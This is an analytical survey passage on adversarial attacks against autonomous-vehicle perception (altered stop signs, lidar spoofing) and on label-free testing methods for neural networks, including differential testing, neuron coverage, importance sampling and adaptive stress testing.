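In a hypothetical example, an attack that hides a sign with 90% probability at each of ten moments succeeds at all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. An attack that fakes a sign with 10% probability at each moment succeeds at least once 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the time. Someone who looked only at the single-moment probabilities would think the first attack far more dangerous.

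Independence is a strong assumption, because a sticker that fools the camera at one moment will often fool it at the next. If the outcome were the same at all ten moments, the overall rates would be 90% and 10%, the same as for a single moment. Real attacks presumably fall between these two cases.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to recalculate the success of older attacks on research models, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. In this test, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

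| Attack that hides a stop sign | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The team that designed SIB had also published an attack that fakes a stop sign. Frame by frame, it scored only about a third as high as their hiding attack, but its estimated success rate against a car with sign memory was 87.6%. So a model-level score can greatly overstate the risk from one attack and understate the risk from another, even when the same team designed both for the same model. Model-level scores can also exaggerate the value of a new technique. One refinement to faking attacks raised the per-frame score by more than 20%, but raised the estimated system-level success rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

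Sign memory convincingly explains some of the results on real cars, but not all of them. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had it. The low test speed also matters, because a car that starts 50 metres from a sign has about 22 seconds to notice it at 5 mph but only about three seconds at 35 mph. If one detection is enough, the slow approach favours the car, and hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds.

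### From a missed sign to a missed stop

The cars in that study only had to display a sign. In an earlier simulation study with the same lead author, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car would fail to stop. They filmed altered stop signs outdoors and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The test was closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what it would see next.

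The older attacks made the detectors miss the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average. Yet at 25 to 35 mph, they never caused the car to run a stop sign it would otherwise have stopped for. The attacks worked best at long range, where a miss has little effect. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still recognised the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The car's software was therefore still tracking the sign when the car needed to brake.

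The 71.2% was also inflated. It is the average of nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and in the five farthest, that detector never recognised the unaltered sign either. An unaltered sign would have scored about 66% by the same calculation, so a per-frame success rate means little without the miss rate for an unaltered sign.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. For RP2 at 25 mph, the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%, while the model-level score, average per-frame success, rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%.

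The original finding of zero violations also depended on how the simulated car was set up. With six other combinations of tracking and braking settings, one of the older attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. An older attack that used a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%.

### How few studies test the whole system

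Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the evaluations in 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 measured how a vehicle behaved. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied kind, the share was 7.4%. In comparable surveys of security research, the share was 100% for drones and 94% for speech recognition. One reason for the gap is that an automated test vehicle can cost $250,000 and needs a safe place to drive. Shen and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attack on an object detector could succeed in up to 98% of frames without disrupting the tracking software.

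Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues began with 9,748 search results and read the 50 most relevant papers in full. Only 21 of the 50 attacked a vehicle's neural networks and reported a resulting failure of the whole vehicle. The search terms were very broad, so the initial count does not indicate the field's size.

In the most recent of these surveys, *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) cover 121 papers on attacks through the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. Researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors. Such a system may still detect an object with its camera after an attacker has removed the object from the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues also found that an error usually has to last for several frames and appear close to the vehicle before it causes hard braking or a crash. But many attacks are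 weakest at close range, where the sensors receive the most detail.

Research pipelines can also leave out ordinary safeguards. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, may predict no movement for an object that is barely moving. Zhang and colleagues point out that one published attack might not work on Apollo for this reason, because it relied on a parked car appearing to set off. Later stages can also make errors worse. If an attacker fakes a vehicle at medium range, the prediction module may forecast that the vehicle will soon cut in, and the car may brake hard. A test of the detector alone would miss both effects.

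### Tests on moving vehicles

Recent lidar experiments are less reassuring than the sign tests. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at the same 2025 conference, reports roadside laser attacks on a moving car. Earlier physical tests had gone no faster than 5 km/h. At 60 km/h, their attack hid objects from the lidar with at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the car's braking distance.

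The researchers then attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source system, which they describe as a first for this kind of attack. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock car. The crash is direct evidence of a system-level failure, which therefore doesn't have to be inferred from a model's score.

The work by Sato and colleagues does not show that the same attack would defeat a commercial robotaxi. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, and the attack needs specialised equipment. Some newer lidars can partly recognise their own pulses. A version of the attack designed for these lidars succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away. If the hidden object reappears at that point, a car that needs 20 metres to brake should still be able to stop.

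Other studies examined attacks on different parts of the vehicle. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that laser attacks on real ground vehicles shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, for all three localisation methods tested. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add or hide objects in lidar data and found that this could trigger hazardous behaviour in Autoware. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examined attacks on OpenPilot, a widely used driver-assistance system, and included automatic emergency braking and the human driver in the assessment. Treating both as part of the system is sensible for a car whose driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

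Two studies also measured closed-loop outcomes or argued for measuring them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons about a scene before choosing a path. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop tests of the first version and 48% of the second. These figures count manipulated paths, not crashes, but the successful attacks typically led to new safety violations. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which included a test on a small model car, studied attempts to divert a vehicle from its route over many successive decisions. A frame-by-frame accuracy score would give little information about such an attack.

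### Two readings of the low success rates

The commercial sign tests can be read as reassuring. Wang and colleagues chose the three attacks most likely to work on unfamiliar systems, reproduced them with success rates close to or above the published ones, and tried them on the cars in good light. Nearly all the attempts failed, even though the cars had no help from a map, because the signs on the car-park roof were not on any map. Someone who copies a published sticker design and puts it on a stop sign will probably not affect most of these cars.

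The tests may instead show the limits of attacks designed for other models. Nobody adapted the stickers to the four cars, so the tests included no adaptive attack. The 2023 simulations support this reading, because attacks that had caused no violations became effective once their designers considered the whole vehicle.

Both readings are partly right, but they concern different attackers. The low rates are good evidence about copied attacks but weak evidence about a skilled team that has bought or rented the target car. Such a team would still have to test its designs much more slowly than a malware author does. Wang and colleagues took more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, while a malware author can check hundreds of files against a classifier in that time. However, the team needs only one design that works reliably, and the results for C2 show that such designs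 can exist even without adaptation.

We can conclude little about faked signs from either reading, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. Their formulas suggest that faking is easier against a car that keeps detected signs in memory. They list only one earlier study that tried faked signs on a commercial car, and it used a single Tesla model.

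## Generating tests that need no human labels

Testing altered road signs on real cars is slow, but the right answer is known, because a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign. A program can generate a million altered images or files overnight, but nobody has time to decide how a correct system should respond to each one, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem.

Researchers have tried to replace human labels with rules that a computer can check. They have also borrowed the idea of coverage from ordinary software testing to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a model. The rules have proved useful within limits, but the case for coverage is much weaker.

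### Two substitutes for a label

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same job and looks for disagreement. If one malware classifier labels a file harmless and another labels it malicious, one of them is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to find the error, although someone may still have to work out which system is wrong. Engineers have long tested C compilers and PDF viewers this way.

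Metamorphic testing needs only one system, and compares its answers to two related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 to ten decimal places, but does know that sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the method to automated driving, gives the general form. Let p be the program, g a change to the input and h the matching change to the output. Then for every input x,

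p(g(x)) = h(p(x)).

For the sine function, g and h both reverse the sign. For steering software, g might darken the camera image slightly, and h would leave the steering angle unchanged. Researchers who test attacks on malware classifiers use a similar rule when they assume that an altered file is still malicious if it does what the original did.

Both methods check whether answers are consistent, which is easier than checking whether they are correct. A perception model that misses a wheelchair user in a bright image and again in a darker copy passes the metamorphic test. If three models all miss the wheelchair user, they pass the differential test too.

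### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) combined differential testing with a measure of how thorough the tests are. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, whose behaviour depends more on learned numbers than on lines of code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of code in each of their models.

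They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single output. If the output exceeds a chosen threshold t, the neuron counts as activated. Then

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t for at least one test input) / (total number of neurons).

The search begins with an unlabelled input, or seed, for which all the models give the same answer. The program picks one model at random and gradually changes the input, aiming to change that model's answer but not the others'. It also tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pursuing both goals together is meant to keep the search from finding the same fault repeatedly.

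The changes have to be realistic, or a disagreement would mean little. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed the program to brighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a small rectangle, or add tiny black patches like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the program could add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but could not remove any, since that might stop the app from working.

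They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, and ran the search from 2,000 random seeds. The last column of the table gives the coverage that ten ordinary test inputs achieved at a threshold of 0.75.

| Dataset | Disagreements found per model | Neurons activated by ten random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 | 26% to 33% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 | 0.3% to 1.5% |
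| Driving images (Udacity) | 1,720 to 1,930 | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| PDF files | 789 to 1,253 | 17% to 20% |
| Android apps | 2,000 | 10% to 29% |

In one driving example, a model correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The program took about a second on average to find each disagreement on a laptop. Its tests activated 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial images. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in the three digit models.

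These numbers are impressive for 2017, but they are not error rates, because the program searched for failures and nobody knows how often a car's camera would record images like the ones it made. The results do show that failures exist close to most ordinary inputs, which counting errors on a test set cannot show. The Android result needs more caution because the program changed lists of features, and Pei and colleagues do not report building working apps that match the changed lists.

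They also used the disagreements to improve models. Adding 100 of the generated digits to the training data, labelled with the models' majority answer, raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random or adversarial images did. Differential testing can also help to find labelling errors. In another trial, they compared a clean model with one trained on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. They identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples from the images on which the two models disagreed.

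### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used metamorphic testing on three models that predict a steering angle from camera images. The models had placed second, third and sixth in a public contest run by Udacity. The program altered real images by changing the brightness or contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring them, or adding artificial rain or fog. A small change of this kind should hardly affect the steering.

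An exact rule would raise too many false alarms, because a driver can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed some error. If a is the angle that the human driver chose for the original image and b is the model's answer to the altered image, the model passes when

(a − b)² ≤ λ × (the model's mean squared error on the original images),

where λ sets how much extra error to tolerate. They report thousands of violations across the three models, many of which could have led to a crash on a real road.

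This rule still depends on human labels, in this case the driver's steering, but it reuses each label for every altered copy of an image. Collecting the labels takes little work because the car recorded the steering automatically. They also make the test stronger than a pure consistency check, since a model that steers wrongly on both the original and the copy can still fail.

Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.41 on the images that broke the rule, compared with 0.035 on their originals, as evidence that the violations are real errors. This evidence is weak because the program selected those images for their large errors, which made a higher average almost certain.

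Rotation caused another difficulty, because rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so a different answer need not be a mistake. Tian and colleagues therefore reported violations only for types of alteration that kept the model's average error close to its error on the original images. This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also hide the worst faults. If a model failed on nearly every foggy image, its average error in fog would be high, and the filter would discard those failures because fog might have changed the correct angle. A person could look at a few of the images and tell whether the fog had changed the correct angle or the model had failed.

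The tests also compared angles for individual images instead of running the model in a closed loop, so they cannot show how many of the errors a vehicle would have corrected a moment later.

DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose combinations of alterations. In one part of the third-placed model, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. A fixed set of 7,000 altered copies raised this to 75%, while a search guided by coverage reached 88% with only 254 images. The search clearly activates neurons, but Tian and colleagues offer mixed evidence that this helps to find errors. Coverage had a strong correlation with steering angle in one model (0.78) but almost none in the other two (−0.10 and −0.11). They count all three as support because each is statistically significant, but even a negligible correlation becomes significant with enough images.

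### How the threshold changes the answer

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold, and no value is obviously right. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a single test set through a 54-layer image classifier. The test set activated 99.95% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.3 but only 20% at 0.9.

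At low activation thresholds, almost any test set achieves high neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports finding further errors after coverage had reached 100%. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues gave a digit classifier 800 images of a single digit, which activated every neuron at a threshold of zero. A tester relying on that figure would have judged the test complete without trying the other nine digits.

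Results from different teams are also hard to compare. DeepXplore reported that the full MNIST test set activated 58% of the neurons in LeNet-1, a small, standard digit classifier, at a threshold of 0.75. Usman and colleagues reported 24% for the same design, test set and threshold. The two teams used separately trained copies of the network, and may have counted neurons or scaled their outputs differently.

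One stricter measure divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the range seen in training. Usman and colleagues compared several measures by replacing up to 10% of a clean test set with adversarial images. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 88.5%. Boundary coverage rose, but plain neuron coverage stayed about the same at three of the four thresholds tested. In a second trial, they used images with a small white square that an attacker had trained the model to respond to. Boundary coverage rose again, but plain neuron coverage did not detect these images at any threshold.

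Boundary coverage may therefore be useful, though perhaps more for flagging unfamiliar inputs than for measuring how thorough the tests are. The adversarial images in that comparison were also heavily altered, which made them easier to notice.

### Coverage, defects and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues ran the largest early check of whether coverage is worth pursuing. They trained 25 image classifiers of various designs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the successful adversarial images from each attack. They then calculated 25 measures, including eight of coverage and two of robustness, for the resulting 100 models, counting the originals. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

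They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model with higher coverage is also the more robust in every pair of models, −1 if it never is, and around 0 if there is no pattern. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to the input is needed to fool a model. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so models with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly easier to fool. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one, for a version of boundary coverage on one of the two datasets.

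In this first comparison, Dong and colleagues held the test set fixed and compared models, which doesn't quite address the question of a tester who has one model and wants to know which tests to run. Their second comparison is more relevant. They calculated how much the adversarial images raised each model's coverage and how much more robust the model became after retraining on them. No coverage measure correlated positively with the improvement in robustness.

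*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes two 2020 studies of tests generated to raise coverage, and repeats one of them. Yan and colleagues used the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter to generate images, then retrained models on them. The models did not steadily improve as coverage rose, and DeepHunter found fewer errors than a standard gradient-based attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified such an attack to reward activating more neurons, which made it worse at producing adversarial images.

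Yang and colleagues repeated the work of Yan and colleagues with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger model. They also tested coverage more directly. They formed two groups from the generated images that a model had misclassified, one of images that activated new neurons and one of images that did not. If coverage matters, retraining on the first group should produce better models. They found no statistically significant difference on any of their 11 quality measures.

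That result is evidence against coverage, but it does not prove that coverage has no effect. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if coverage made no difference. The 11 p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, and two were fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger experiment might find a small benefit.

Their other findings are more favourable to automatically generated tests. Gradient-based attacks again found more errors, but retraining a model on those errors did not protect it against DeepHunter's images, and tended to make it do worse on them. The two methods evidently find different faults, which is a good reason to run both. Yan and colleagues had suspected that the difference arose because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient-based attacks cannot. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to simple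 changes of pixel values, the retrained models were still not protected against its images. DeepHunter probably finds different faults more because it alters images in varied ways than because it pursues coverage.

### The defence of coverage

Supporters of coverage have replied that the early measures were too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, that has no threshold. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the neuron's outputs across the tests. For a whole layer, it also accounts for how the outputs of different neurons vary together. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the older measures at ranking test sets and guiding the generation of new tests.

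Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not behave as a coverage measure should. Suppose that two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set appears less thorough. Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this and proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final score is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the other two never count and the score stays at 100. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42% in practice. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

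Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues judged success. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images must score higher than 10,000 or even 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images. The copies might have more varied effects on the network, even though the assumption seems obvious to a person. In another, they assumed that a set of adversarial images must score higher than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, because a set of bizarre inputs may expose many faults while leaving most of the model's ordinary behaviour untested.

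Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped design a rival measure, but their objections to NLC seem sound and the arithmetic is easy to check. The distinction between coverage and fault-finding also partly answers the earlier negative studies, which judged coverage largely by adversarial images. A test set that exercises the model broadly could be valuable even if it doesn't help against attackers.

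This defence removes the main reason for wanting high coverage without supplying another. Studies of ordinary software have also questioned whether code coverage is a strong indicator of how many faults a set of tests will find. It is still useful as a warning, because a line that never ran is certainly untested. Neuron coverage might be useful in the same way. Usman and colleagues found that the test images for a small model that tracks an aircraft's position on a runway left about a third of its neurons inactive, even with a threshold of zero, and they suggest that the images may not have tested the model sufficiently. High coverage shows very little, and low coverage is only a reason to look more closely, because the model may not need the inactive neurons.

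### Shared errors

Differential testing does not depend on coverage, but it fails when every system makes the same mistake. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, arguing that developers mostly build and train their networks independently. They did not measure how often systems share a mistake. Their own three driving models were not very independent, since all three were variations on one Nvidia design and the team had trained them on the same Udacity images.

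Shared errors are likely. Knight and Leveson found many even in ordinary programs that were written separately. Networks trained on the same examples also share the gaps in those examples. If the training images contain no horses on motorways, three models trained on them may well all miss a horse there. A differential test using every antivirus product on VirusTotal would not have flagged the 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024 that all the products missed at first.

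Pei and colleagues found that disagreements between similar models are harder to find. They trained pairs of digit classifiers on nearly the same 60,000 images. When the training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 rounds. When they differed by 10,000 images, it took 257 rounds on average to find one. A differential test may therefore find nothing because the models are very good or just because they are very similar.

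For two malware classifiers, which can only answer "malicious" or "harmless", the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of files on which they disagree and s the share on which both are wrong. Each disagreement is one error by one classifier, and each shared mistake is an error by both, so

average error rate = d/2 + s.

Without labels, the tester can measure d but not s. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 2% of files. If they are never wrong together, their average error rate is 1%. If they are also wrong together on another 5% of files, it is 6%. The differential test gives the same result in both cases, so it sets a lower limit on the average error rate but no upper limit.

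An attacker has an incentive to make s as large as possible. Malware that every product misses is worth more than malware that only one misses, and checking services such as AVCheck let customers look for malware that went undetected by all of them. When detectors are under attack, the files that matter most may be the ones on which they all agree.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Testers also want to know how accurate a model is on new, unlabelled data, such as this month's files or images from a new city. One simple method is to average the model's confidence on the new data. This estimates its accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and similarly at other levels. Another method uses an input's distance from the decision boundary, where the model's answer would change. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites one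 such tool, Aries, which relies on the assumption that a model will be about as accurate on new inputs as it was on labelled inputs at a similar distance from the boundary.

These assumptions are reasonable when the new data resemble the old. Drift weakens them, because a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of input it has never seen. An attacker can also break them deliberately. Adversarial images can produce wrong answers with high confidence, and Dong et al. and Yang et al. both measure attacks partly by the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. An attacker who pushes malware well past the decision boundary, into the region where the classifier is normally right, raises the estimated accuracy while lowering the true accuracy.

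A less ambitious approach is to use the model to choose which inputs people label, usually those it is least certain about or those on which several models disagree. In ordinary use, this is a sensible way to find more errors for the same amount of work, but the errors are not a representative sample. If people label the 500 files the model is least certain about, out of 100,000, and find 100 mistakes, they can't assume a 20% error rate for the full set, and the labels give no information about mistakes among the other 99,500.

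Attackers can also exploit selection by uncertainty, because malware that the classifier confidently labels as harmless will never reach an analyst who sees only uncertain cases. The drift alarms described earlier have the same weakness.

Labelling a random sample of inputs avoids relying on the model's confidence. If the model makes no errors on 300 random inputs, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 1%. A company could spend most of its labelling budget on doubtful cases and the rest on a small random sample. That sample would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the current mixture of inputs, and an attacker could not be sure of avoiding it. The sample would still be unlikely to catch an attack that appears only once in 100,000 files.

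## Simulation and accelerated testing for automated driving

A driving simulator removes most of the labelling work. It places a pedestrian on the road before it draws the camera image, so the correct answer is known before the perception stack receives any input. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian, nobody has to study the images to know that something went wrong. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) recommends simulated environments to researchers studying adversarial inputs because people would otherwise have to label each unusual input.

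Simulated miles are also easy to accumulate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waymo had simulated 15 billion of them by early 2021. That is more than the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated a fleet would need to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The number of miles is therefore not the main obstacle, although a developer may have to start again whenever the car changes. The value of a simulated mile as evidence depends on how closely the simulated traffic and sensors match real ones.

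### Replayed logs, designed scenarios and closed loops

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive. The software receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a path, which testers compare with the human driver's. This is open-loop testing, because the proposed path has no effect on what the software receives next. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) explain that the car returns to its recorded position at every time step, so it never has to deal with the results of its errors. A car that drifted ten centimetres towards the kerb every second would look almost perfect in such a test, but on a real road it would be on the pavement within half a minute. Zeng and Dong cite a study in which models with similar open-loop errors had success rates from 20% to 100% when they had to drive through complex city traffic.

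Recorded drives are still a good source of test material. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score stretches of recorded traffic for danger, so that testers can start with the most hazardous. On one dataset, it ranked a hazardous stretch above a harmless one about 79% of the time, so a tester who kept only the highest-scoring stretches would miss some real hazards.

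Engineers can also design a scenario, such as a car cutting in, and vary the distance and speed. Feng and colleagues note that existing methods handled only simple manoeuvres by very few vehicles over a few seconds, whereas a car on a highway may meet hundreds of vehicles over several hours.

In closed-loop simulation, what the car does affects what happens next, so if it brakes, the driver behind has to react. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, renders the whole scene from 3D models, so the car can move freely, but the images differ visibly from real camera data. NAVSIM starts from real recordings and lets the car leave its recorded path, but it cannot show anything the original sensors did not capture. A closed loop also requires a model of how other road users would respond, and errors in that model affect the results.

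### Importance sampling

Even a perfect simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs drawn from the test distribution,

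estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all runs i, of F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each run has weight p/q, its probability in traffic divided by its probability in the test. If the test makes a scenario 10,000 times as common as it is in traffic, a failure in that scenario counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a car fails once in a million runs. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce them. If the test makes every failure 10,000 times as common, the car fails once in 100 runs, and 10,000 runs are enough. The 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000, add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives one in a million. (The 10% is one standard error. To be 95% confident of being within 10%,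 a tester would need about four times as many runs with either method.)

Ideally, every run would have the same weight. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the best possible test distribution would give an estimate with no random error, but that constructing it requires the failure probability, which is what the test is meant to estimate. In practice the weights vary, and they vary more in long, busy scenes because a run's weight is the product of a ratio for every altered choice. If a test alters 100 choices by other drivers and each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the weights could range from about 0.00003 to 14,000. A few runs with huge weights would then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this as the reason most such methods have been limited to short scenes with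 few moving objects.

A more dangerous error occurs when the test neglects one kind of failure. Suppose the car fails on average once per million runs, with 0.6 of those failures caused by vehicles cutting in and 0.4 by objects lying in the road. If the test makes cut-ins common but never puts an object in the road, the estimate will settle at 0.6 per million. More runs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

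The formula gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, as long as every kind of failure has some chance of appearing in the test. This is little protection against underestimating the risk. Suppose the test includes the failures caused by objects, but makes them ten times rarer than in real traffic. In 10,000 runs, a tester has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing even one. Of 2,500 testers, about 2,499 would report roughly 0.6 failures per million runs. The other would see one failure with a weight of 10 and report about 1,000 per million. The average of their estimates would be correct, but nearly every tester would underestimate the risk and see no sign of the error in their data.

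### Adaptive stress testing

Some testers only want to find failures and do not need to estimate a failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most probable way a system could fail. A learning program controls the random parts of the simulated environment. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for each improbable event it uses. Lee applied the method to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft.

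In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted the technique to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The testing program controlled how one or two pedestrians moved and how far the car's sensors misjudged their positions and speeds. It lost at least 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre left between the car and the nearest pedestrian. It also lost more points the more a pedestrian departed from walking steadily ahead. Koren and colleagues compared two search methods.

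| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | At fault in the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting close to the lane | 491 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting two metres further back | 1.85 million | 800,000 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Reinforcement learning also found collisions that were more probable than those tree search found in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning always needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but their figures give 43% for the second scenario. They also multiplied the tree-search counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs, so the real advantage in steps is smaller than it appears in the table.

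The last column shows that a collision is an incomplete oracle. In the second scenario, the car ignored a pedestrian on the pavement until they stepped into the road, and its designers could fix this by making it monitor the area beyond the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, which gives the designers no useful information. Koren and colleagues conclude that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires formal rules about blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the original method tends to find unavoidable crashes and the same types of crash repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the scoring produced a wider range of failures.

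The "most probable" collision is also only as realistic as the model of pedestrians. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with random variations whose size they chose themselves. Their simulated sensors could misjudge a pedestrian's position but never missed a pedestrian. The experiment therefore tested how the car plans with noisy measurements, and could not show whether a perception stack overlooks wheelchair users.

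A search for failures is a poor basis for estimating how often they occur. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that a search may converge on a single type of failure, while estimating the failure rate efficiently often requires sampling several types.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a car in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The better a system is, the fewer failures there are to learn from. After 300,000 training attempts, the final version of the humanoid fell only once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers therefore trained a predictor on failures from earlier versions of the same system, which failed much more often.

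To find a failure, the program generates many starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. To estimate the failure rate, it samples starting conditions in proportion to their natural probability times the square root of their predicted chance of failure, then reweights the results using importance sampling. The search figures are medians for five versions of each system. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

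| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the predictor found failures with 198 times fewer runs in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the searches were 27 and 61 times as fast. Estimating the failure rate took only about 14 and 34 times fewer runs. This smaller reduction is to be expected, since a search has to find only one weakness while an estimate has to cover all of them.

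The results from Uesato and colleagues are good evidence that random testing can create false confidence. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. They knew their estimates were accurate because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which nobody could do with a real car.

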